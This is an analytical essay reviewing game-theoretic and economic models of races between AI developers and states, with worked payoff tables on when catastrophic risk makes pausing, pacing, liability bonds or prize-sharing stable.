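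A new competitor makes the other laboratories go faster because each has one more rival to beat to the prize and is responsible for a smaller part of the total danger. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the others may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises with each laboratory from the first to the fifth.

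Competition can also make firms wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. I doubt this does much to slow a race for a decisive advantage, since a firm that waits for a rival's results may have lost by the time they arrive. Waiting is more plausible for ordinary products, where a second firm can copy what worked and avoid what didn't.

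### When carelessness spreads

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choice in advance. In an evolutionary model, developers try a strategy and copy whoever is doing better. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a large population of developers that meet in pairs and race. A safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one moves at a higher speed *v* but has a chance *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. If both are equally fast, they share the prize.

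Suppose the prize is close and much more valuable than anything the developers can earn on the way. Call what each of two safe developers earns 1. Two unsafe ones also share the prize but get it sooner, so each earns (1 − *p*) × *v*. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns twice that, and the safe one gets nothing. With *v* = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | What tends to spread |
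|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | Unsafe development |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Unsafe development |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | Unsafe development |
| 80% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Safe development |

At 60 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent it is a stag hunt, because a developer with a safe rival would rather be safe too. Unsafe development still spreads, because it earns more on average in an evenly mixed population. Half the time a safe developer earns 1, and otherwise it earns nothing, so it averages 0.5, while an unsafe one averages about 0.68.

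In general, developers are better off if all of them are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, but safety spreads on its own only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). At *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, developers end up unsafe by copying each other, which is worse for all of them, and regulation would help. Above 78 percent, they learn to be safe without regulation. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the other four.

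Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would backfire when the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, since everyone in the race gains from going faster. But the setback they model is much milder than human extinction, because at worst a developer ends up with nothing. They also tried letting a setback hurt the unsafe developer's rival, which didn't change the thresholds. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race, and their measure of welfare counts only the developers.

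Suppose the setback were worse and also cost each developer nine times what it earns when both are safe. Two unsafe developers would then earn (1 − *p*) × 1.5 − 9*p* each, which is more than 1 only if *p* is below about 5 percent. So the advice against regulation may be right when developers risk losing their investment, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe.

If the prize is far away, speed matters less and what developers earn along the way matters more. Developers can then do well by starting out safe and afterwards copying their rival's last move. Such a developer loses a little to an unsafe rival in the first round but not in the thousands that follow. With the values that Han and colleagues use, and no chance that unsafe developers are caught, this strategy beats always being unsafe once the chance of a setback exceeds 25 percent. But developers would all earn more by being unsafe until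 that chance reaches 50 percent, so between 25 and 50 percent they are more careful than their own earnings justify. The case for regulating them therefore depends partly on how soon they expect the prize.

How much competition lowers safety also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same developers in a network where a few have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe development was much less common in this network, and a regulator could influence the whole population through the few well-connected developers. Arranging the developers in a grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. The network result is encouraging for the AI industry as a whole, which has thousands of small firms, but the handful of companies at the frontier all compete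 with one another, which is closer to the original model.

### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a version of this race online. In each round, each member of a pair chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine, and players didn't know which round would be the last. Winners who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this rose with their share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

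The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that generally risk-averse people would play more safely than others. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. This nearly doubled the odds that a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe would choose the unsafe option.

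The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices if both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant, and it stopped being significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. They also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. Unsafe players could ruin only themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more careful if they could ruin everybody.

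Like most of the models, the experiment also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review from March 2026, points out that existing models largely focus on such winner-take-all races, although AI development need not be winner-take-all if developers cooperate on safety tests or agree to share their profits.

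## When two rivals would both rather pause

In most of the models so far, somebody always builds the AI, and developers choose only how carefully to do it. Suppose instead that two developers can each either race or pause, and that nobody builds the AI if both pause. Whether they have reason to pause depends largely on how dangerous they think the AI would be.

Suppose each developer values a safe win at 1, losing to a rival's safe AI at −1, a catastrophe at −9, and a pause by both at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to come first. If only one races, it comes first. The chance of a catastrophe is the same whoever builds the AI.

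Suppose that chance is 5 percent. A developer that races alone has a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 9, which averages 0.5. If it pauses while its rival races, it has a 95 percent chance of losing 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 9, which averages −1.4. If both race, the possible wins and defeats cancel out, and only the 5 percent chance of losing 9 remains, or −0.45. The same sums at 20 percent give a different game:

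| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

At 5 percent, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. At 20 percent, a developer would rather pause if its rival pauses, because it would lose 1 on average by racing alone. But it would still rather race if its rival races.

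This set-up comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher. The game changes at 10 percent, which is also a lone builder's break-even chance, because racing against a paused rival is the same as building alone.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that nothing like nuclear deterrence can work for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash thinks building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In the model, the threshold is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than a win is good. And in the stag hunt, a developer holds back because it fears its own AI, not because it fears retaliation.

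The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when each developer prefers a pause by both to racing alone. A developer isn't defeated in either of those outcomes, so how bad defeat would be doesn't affect when the change happens. A government therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma by pointing out how terrible it would be to lose.

The value of winning does matter. One commenter on the post noted that an individual leader who builds superintelligence quickly could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. With Bostrom's figures for a much longer life, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of catastrophe reached 97 percent. If defeat is less bad than winning is good, two developers may prefer a race to a mutual pause when the danger is very low. With defeat valued at −0.5, for example, both prefer to race if the chance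 of catastrophe is below 2.7 percent.

### How much trust a pause needs

In a stag hunt, a developer should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, racing gains it 0.8 if the rival races (−1.8 rather than −2.6) and costs it 1 if the rival pauses. Pausing is better if the rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. Fear of defeat doesn't change the game, but it does raise this figure:

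| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed if defeat is −1 | Confidence needed if defeat is −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Katzke and Futerman call the race to ASI a trust dilemma and also argue, in general terms, that the worse a race is compared with a pause, the less sure a state has to be that its rival is keeping to an agreement. They conclude that imperfect ways of checking could be enough. That follows if both states think the danger is large, but a state that puts it at 11 percent and dreads defeat would need to be almost certain that its rival was complying.

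They also argue that the United States and China would both prefer not to build ASI if it brought a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. A non-negligible chance is not enough, because 5 percent is hardly negligible and still gives a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is stronger if the dangers are combined. Suppose ASI has a 5 percent chance of escaping control, and racing has a separate 10 percent chance of starting a war that is just as bad. The total chance of disaster is then 14.5 percent, and racing alone is worth −0.45 rather than 0.5.

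Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, thinks a safety treaty with China is "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that the other would. In the model, a state that puts the danger at 20 percent is not tempted to break out, but it may have good reason to fear a state that puts the danger at 5 percent. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state then expects −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from pausing, so it races too, even though it would much rather both stopped.

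### When two racers are more dangerous than one

The chance of a catastrophe may also depend on how many developers are racing. A developer with no close rival has less reason to cut corners, so the chance might be 5 percent if one developer races and 20 percent if two do. Alternatively, if each racer adds an independent 20 percent risk because the loser's AI could also escape, the chance is 36 percent when both race.

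| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% alone, 20% together | 0 | 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.4 | Chicken |
| 20% alone, 36% together | 0 | −1 | −3.24 | −2.6 | Pausing is always better |

In the game of chicken, each developer would like to race alone but would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than join a dangerous race. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it won't stop, for example by announcing enormous data centres. If both do this and neither believes the other, both race, which is the worst outcome. If the danger from a lone racer is 5 percent, the game is chicken when a race between two raises the danger above about 16 percent, and a prisoner's dilemma when the danger stays below that.

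When each racer adds its own danger, a developer may have no reason to race even if its rival does, a possibility the post's author mentions in reply to a comment. With the numbers here, pausing is better whatever the rival does once each racer's own risk exceeds 11.1 percent. The game is a stag hunt only between 10 and 11.1 percent, and a prisoner's dilemma below 10 percent. A developer that believes its own system might escape and ruin everyone can't justify building it merely by saying that somebody else's might escape too.

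### If somebody will build AGI anyway

A complete pause may be too much to hope for. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than a half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both countries’ payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

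Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30 percent. If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of 10 or 2, for an average payoff of 6. If one accelerates alone, its chance of coming first rises to 70 percent and its average payoff becomes 7.6 minus *c*.

| Cost of added danger | Both at baseline | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Stay at baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
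| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 1.6 here, and a stag hunt if *c* is greater. The prize for coming first therefore matters only to the extent that accelerating makes winning more likely. If accelerating raised the chance of winning from 50 to only 55 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.4.

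Once the rival has accelerated, though, the size of *c* doesn't affect the other country's choice. Both countries bear *c* whatever the second one does, so the second always does better by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration increased *c*, that country might prefer to stay at the baseline.

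Abraham and colleagues also let the race last many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint can be stable in the example with *c* at 1, provided a country earns enough more per round when both are careful than it would by accelerating alone. The difference has to be at least 0.07 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 0.6 if the chance is 50 percent. So restraint gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, unless the countries also come to see it as more dangerous.

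Countries that can react to each other can also cooperate if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other accelerates. This works if AGI is far enough off and both earn more in the meantime when both are careful, but each must notice when the other speeds up.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. The model starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Repeated play makes this rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds a danger that builds up over time, from misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology.

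### Unequal rivals and four possible worlds

The countries in these examples are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one be ahead and ask when a moratorium on ASI would serve both. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses and wins has none. Four other numbers determine what the states do:

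- The *capability gap* is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage* works like enmity. At 0, the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, and at 1 it gets nothing.
- The *cost of uncontrolled ASI* is how bad a catastrophe is, where a safe win is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0.
- *Technological uncertainty* is meant to capture doubts about whether ASI is possible and what it would take. In the formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict, because somebody always gets ASI.

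Depending on the values, the result is one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the front-runner is worried enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

We can work out where these worlds begin for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Skipping precautions gives a racing state a head start of 0.15, and its chance of winning against a pausing rival rises to

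1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82 percent.

A developer that races alone and wins has an 85 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 15 percent chance of losing *C*, the harm from a catastrophe. Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. So a pause by both is stable if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state will pause even against a racing rival if *C* is above about 8.9. Pausing can be worthwhile because the state still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. At parity, the states are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. With the earlier values of 1, −1 and −9, *C* is 4 (the gap of 8 between defeat and catastrophe, divided by the gap of 2 between winning and defeat), which puts the states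 in Trust.

Now let the front-runner be ahead by 0.2, which is more than the laggard can make up by racing. The laggard wins 12 percent of the time if both do the same thing, and 38 percent if it races while the front-runner pauses. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between is Subversion, where the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. So a country that expects to be well ahead can't assume that its rival will pause if it does, because that also depends on how much the rival fears a catastrophe.

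A smaller prize and a less predictable race both make pausing easier. For evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A pause by both is stable if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Doubling the uncertainty helps because cutting corners buys less. A state that races alone then wins 68 percent of the time rather than 82.

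### Where the 15 percent comes from

These thresholds depend heavily on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers. Besides the 5 percent median for human extinction, they cite a finding that 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. In an older survey, researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. But nobody asked these researchers how much more likely a catastrophe would be if a state raced to ASI instead of pausing first.

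The model also uses the 15 percent for both the danger of racing and the head start that racing brings. If we keep the head start at 0.15 and lower only the danger, a pause by two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race is stable above a *C* of 6.8 when the risk is 5 percent, and above 38 when it is 1 percent. The result also assumes that a pause makes ASI perfectly safe. If a 5 percent risk remained after a pause and racing still carried 15 percent, the threshold for *C* would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

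So a moratorium can serve both states over a fairly wide range of assumptions, but not if they think racing is only slightly dangerous. In the model, one state still builds ASI safely and takes the prize after both "pause", so the moratorium is closer to an agreement to finish the safety work first than to an agreement not to build.

Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see uncontrolled ASI as more damaging. They cite opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that governments have set up, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and now campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it's safe. Much of this evidence suggests that people think a catastrophe is more likely, not that they think it would be more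 damaging. Either belief would favour a pause, but only if the people who decide share it, and a government can open a safety institute while still expecting to gain by racing.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

In all these models, a bad enough catastrophe makes a pause possible. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, Tan (2025) uses an economic model of two players close to AGI and finds that a worse catastrophe has no effect on their decision to deploy it. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. If a catastrophe is equally likely either way and would hit both equally hard, the harm cancels out of the comparison.

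The earlier numbers show how. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, deploying first is worth −1 and letting the rival deploy is worth −2.6. Now make the catastrophe much worse:

| Value of a catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −1 | −2.6 | 1.6 |
| −99 | −19 | −20.6 | 1.6 |
| −999 | −199 | −200.6 | 1.6 |

Both options become terrible, but the difference between them stays the same because it comes only from the 80 percent chance that the AI works, in which case the first developer gains 1 instead of losing 1.

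Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Suppose deploying costs 0.2, a catastrophe costs each player 9, and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. With an 80 percent chance of safety, deploying first beats yielding if the prize is worth more than 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 covers the cost of 0.2. But the prize has to be worth more than 2.5 to cover the expected cost of a catastrophe as well. If the prize is worth between 0.25 and 2.5, players deploy at a loss. If a catastrophe costs 99 instead of 9, the upper limit rises to 25 and the lower one stays at 0.25, so the worse catastrophe makes the region 11 times as wide.

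The probability of a catastrophe still affects a player's choice, even though its size cancels out, because the winner is less likely to get anything if the AI is less likely to work. With a prize of 1 and a deployment cost of 0.2, a player would rather yield once the chance of catastrophe passed 80 percent. It would still deploy at 79 percent, so this is little comfort.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back its missiles can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't launch either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Deciding not to deploy AGI doesn't protect a player in this way, because its rival deploys instead. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the argument to Washington and Beijing. It says that both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more,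 and that "we cannot rely on trust" to stop them. Katzke and Futerman disagree, and think trust is what could stop them.

The problem gets worse if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if it deploys and 20 percent if its rival does. If a catastrophe is valued at −9, deploying first is worth 0 and yielding is worth −2.6. If a catastrophe is valued at −99, deploying first is worth −9 and yielding is worth −20.6, so the advantage of being first rises from 2.6 to 11.6. The people who worry most about a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

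### Tan's remedies

One remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pay for it. This cost falls only on the player that goes first, so it doesn't cancel. Tan suggests that developers put up money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an account that an independent custodian holds. The right amount in the model is twice what a catastrophe would cost one player, because it would hit both. In the example it is 18, and players would then deploy only if the prize were worth at least 4.75, the point at which deployment pays for the two of them together. (Counting the rest of the world would raise the figure much further.)

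Tan acknowledges that nobody can put up a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments, and it makes most sense for disasters that people survive. Because nobody could collect the money after an extinction, Tan would also have developers forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This would make the rule more practical than the formula suggests, because under the formula developers lose the money only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. A certain loss of 3.6 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 18. But a state that expected to dominate the world might accept either loss.

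The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause. If the loser gets half, nobody gains by going first. In the example, giving the loser about 47 percent is enough to stop players from deploying before doing so benefits them jointly. The required share rises towards half as the catastrophe gets worse. This works only if the rival believes that the winner will pay.

Both remedies also need somebody to enforce them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, points out that no authority has power over all the players, and proposes a voluntary broker instead. The broker would help AI laboratories exchange computing power, data and research, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment. The exchanges would bring AGI sooner, so the fee has to pay for enough safety research to make up for that. Kapelko finds that the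 broker does more harm than good if too much of this research ends up improving capabilities. Laboratories also have less reason to use the broker if the winner takes everything, because they gain little from a deal that helps their closest rival just as much.

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious AI accident that people survive, would slow anyone down. It would convince the players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that added harm cancels out of each player's decision whether to race. If each trusted itself more than its rival, they might even speed up. Tan allows that an accident could help if it frightened governments into adopting liability rules or prize-sharing.

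### What happens if one side holds back

At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a pause by both is worth 0, deploying first is worth −1, and letting the rival deploy is worth −2.6. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and concludes that players will deploy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares deploying first with a pause by both, and concludes that they could agree not to deploy. Both comparisons use the same payoffs and are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about whether the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't.

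Tan explains the contrast with Abraham and colleagues in a similar way. The countries that Abraham and colleagues consider haven't started racing and can still choose, whereas Tan's players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. But two countries that are already racing can still both pause until one of them deploys. Tan's assumption fits best near the end of the race, when a rival may be weeks from deploying and there is no time to negotiate, and less well years earlier.

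If a pause is possible, a warning shot can also make both sides willing to keep an agreement to pause. Suppose an accident convinces them that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent rather than 5. Their game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does. The accident would make no difference if each side were certain that the other was about to deploy.

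The cancellation also depends on the danger being the same whoever deploys and however fast they go. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes AGI safer, but the two options are always compared at the same moment, so yielding never adds time for that research. If yielding does let the rival slow down, the cancellation fails, and a worse catastrophe gives a developer more reason to yield. In the game of chicken above, yielding lowers the danger from 20 percent to 5. This improves the developer's payoff from −1.8 to −1.4 if the payoff from a catastrophe is −9, and from −19.8 to −5.9 if it is −99.

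Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The usual analysis of a prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because it holds the rival's choice fixed when comparing the developer's options. Suppose the rival can see what the developer does and will certainly race if the developer races. At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, racing then has a payoff of −0.45. Pausing has a payoff of 0 if the rival pauses too and −1.4 if it doesn't, so pausing is better if the rival is more than 68 percent likely to do the same. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold falls to 31 percent.

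Restraint can therefore be worthwhile even when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the rival notices it in time and would rather match it than take advantage of it. At 5 percent, a rival that moves second and cares only about these payoffs would take advantage, since racing alone is worth 0.5 to it. It would need another reason to hold back, such as expecting the developer to start racing again. At 20 percent, the payoffs alone would give it enough reason to hold back.

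## How fast companies go when each can slow down at any time

Most of the games so far give each developer a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, instead lets two firms keep adjusting to each other. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The most advanced AI that alignment research and oversight can keep safe at the time is the safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

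There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The overall chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total), where the total is the hazard added up over time. At a hazard of 9 percent a year, the chance is 8.6 percent after one year and 59 percent after ten. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

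Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies:

- **Racing** means going at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing** means holding AI to a speed that safety work can match. Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it together at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the other picks the best moment to stop and wait for it.

### When pacing pays

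A firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. Let α be the rate at which they grow because of the firm's own progress at full speed, and β the rate at which they shrink because of a rival at full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, the rate is only *g*(α − β). Each firm therefore gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) by pacing, and in return both avoid the hazard. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if

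effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may grow with distance above the threshold. If the actual hazard is the same at every distance, the effective hazard equals it.

If we take the unit of time in the paper's example to be ten years, racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10 percent a year from its rival's. Firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as AI can. The required hazard is (1 − 0.5) × (20 − 10), or 5 percent a year.

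A stream of profits is worth this year's profits divided by (discount rate − growth + hazard). If both firms pace, that comes to 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years' worth of current profits. If both race at a hazard of 9 percent, it comes to 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or 3.45. Here are the results for three constant hazards:

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Pace while ahead of a racing rival | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
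|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 | 4.35 | 5.56 | 3.33 | Racing |
| 9% | 4 | 3.45 | 4.17 | 3.33 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 4 | 3.13 | 3.70 | 3.33 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 3 percent a year, both firms would rather race than pace, so they have no reason to agree to pace. That hazard means a 26 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade. The firms accept it because they count only the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also gave some weight to the harm to everyone else.

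At 9 percent, two firms that could choose their speed only once would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 4 if both paced, but 4.17 by racing while its rival paced. When firms can change speed at any time, the rival can start racing once it sees the other speed up, which leaves the firm that raced first with about 3.45 instead of 4. The threat of a race therefore keeps both firms at the safe pace, provided that each can see the other's progress in time.

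The same firms can also get stuck in a race at 9 percent, because neither gains by slowing down alone. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up and then goes back to racing. It gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, so it gets 3.40, compared with 3.45 from racing all along.

At 12 percent, the firm in front would rather slow down even if its rival never does, because it gets 3.33 by pacing and 3.13 by racing. So racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

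Pacing and racing therefore have different equilibrium cutoffs. Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the effective hazard reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same point at which it becomes worthwhile. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, which is 10 percent in the example. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up all the benefit of its own progress. When both slow down, each recovers some of that benefit because its rival takes fewer of its customers.

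Between the two cutoffs, firms may race even though both would be better off pacing and pacing would be stable once they started. They need a way to switch together more than a penalty for cheating. Below the lower cutoff, a meeting would achieve nothing, and the firms would pace only if somebody changed their payoffs.

### Leaving it too late

Pacing also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety. To pace, two firms above the threshold would have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they would still face the hazard while their profits didn't grow. If the wait is too long, they prefer to keep racing forever.

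With a hazard of 9 percent in the example, firms will wait for up to about 15 months. With a wait that long, waiting and then pacing is worth 3.45, the same as racing. So firms that would have paced if they had started level with safety research will race if it is two years behind. This is an argument for agreeing on a pace early, and it holds even if no one becomes more reckless as AGI approaches.

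### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent. A constant hazard of 9 percent would then rule out the racing equilibrium.

But a constant hazard makes a system just above the threshold as dangerous as one far above it. The hazard might instead start at zero at the threshold and rise steadily with distance above it. In that case, faster safety research makes the race itself less dangerous, because two racing firms move past the threshold more slowly. At *g* = 0.9, a year of racing takes them only as far past it as about five weeks of full-speed progress would. A firm that slows down alone gives up little, but it also avoids little danger.

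The two effects nearly cancel as *g* approaches 1. With the same profits and discount rate, racing remains an equilibrium at any *g* below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 percentage points for each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold. So how sharply the danger rises matters as well as the speed of safety research. Good safety research can make racing pointless if AI becomes very dangerous as soon as it can escape control, but if the danger rises gradually, firms may keep racing slightly ahead of what they can safely handle.

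In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever companies do, even if they spend more on safety, and they know exactly where it is. In reality, companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a company that thinks it is still below the threshold has no reason to slow down.

### If stopping is permanent

Being able to restart helps firms cooperate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop but never restart. They also assume that the danger comes from developing more advanced AI rather than from having it, so a firm that stops keeps earning money from its current systems, and the risk ends once both have stopped.

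If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race eventually ends. A firm that is still developing compares the growth in its own profits with the hazard, and stops when the hazard is larger. With the profit figures from the earlier example, the race ends when the hazard reaches 20 percent a year. The two firms together would do best to stop at 10 percent, because profits grow by only 10 percent a year when both keep developing.

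When a halt is permanent, the two firms can't agree to stop at 10 percent. If one stopped there, the other would carry on until 20 percent, and the first couldn't restart in response. If firms can restart, as in the September paper, the threat of a new race can hold them to an earlier stopping point.

### What makes a laboratory hurry

In Gan's model, laboratories can't respond to each other during the race, but the model separates two reasons for hurrying and puts numbers on them:

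- **The contest.** The laboratory that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize, which makes up half the industry's value. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If it is a year ahead of two level rivals, its chance of winning is 55 percent instead of 33.
- **The shared hazard.** A catastrophe would ruin all the laboratories, but each cares only about its own loss. With three laboratories, each bears a third of the harm that its own speed adds.

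Half the hazard in this model comes from having advanced systems in use, and half comes from training new ones that nobody understands yet. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems that already exist. In Gan's main example, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so delay helps.

When three laboratories race, delaying all of them by a month would lower the total hazard by about 8.25 percentage points, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73. Each laboratory bears a third of the hazard it adds, so it counts only 2.75 points of benefit from its own delay. It would lose 0.25 percent because its profits would come a month later and 2.5 percent because it would be less likely to win the prize. These losses equal the benefit, so it has no reason to slow down further.

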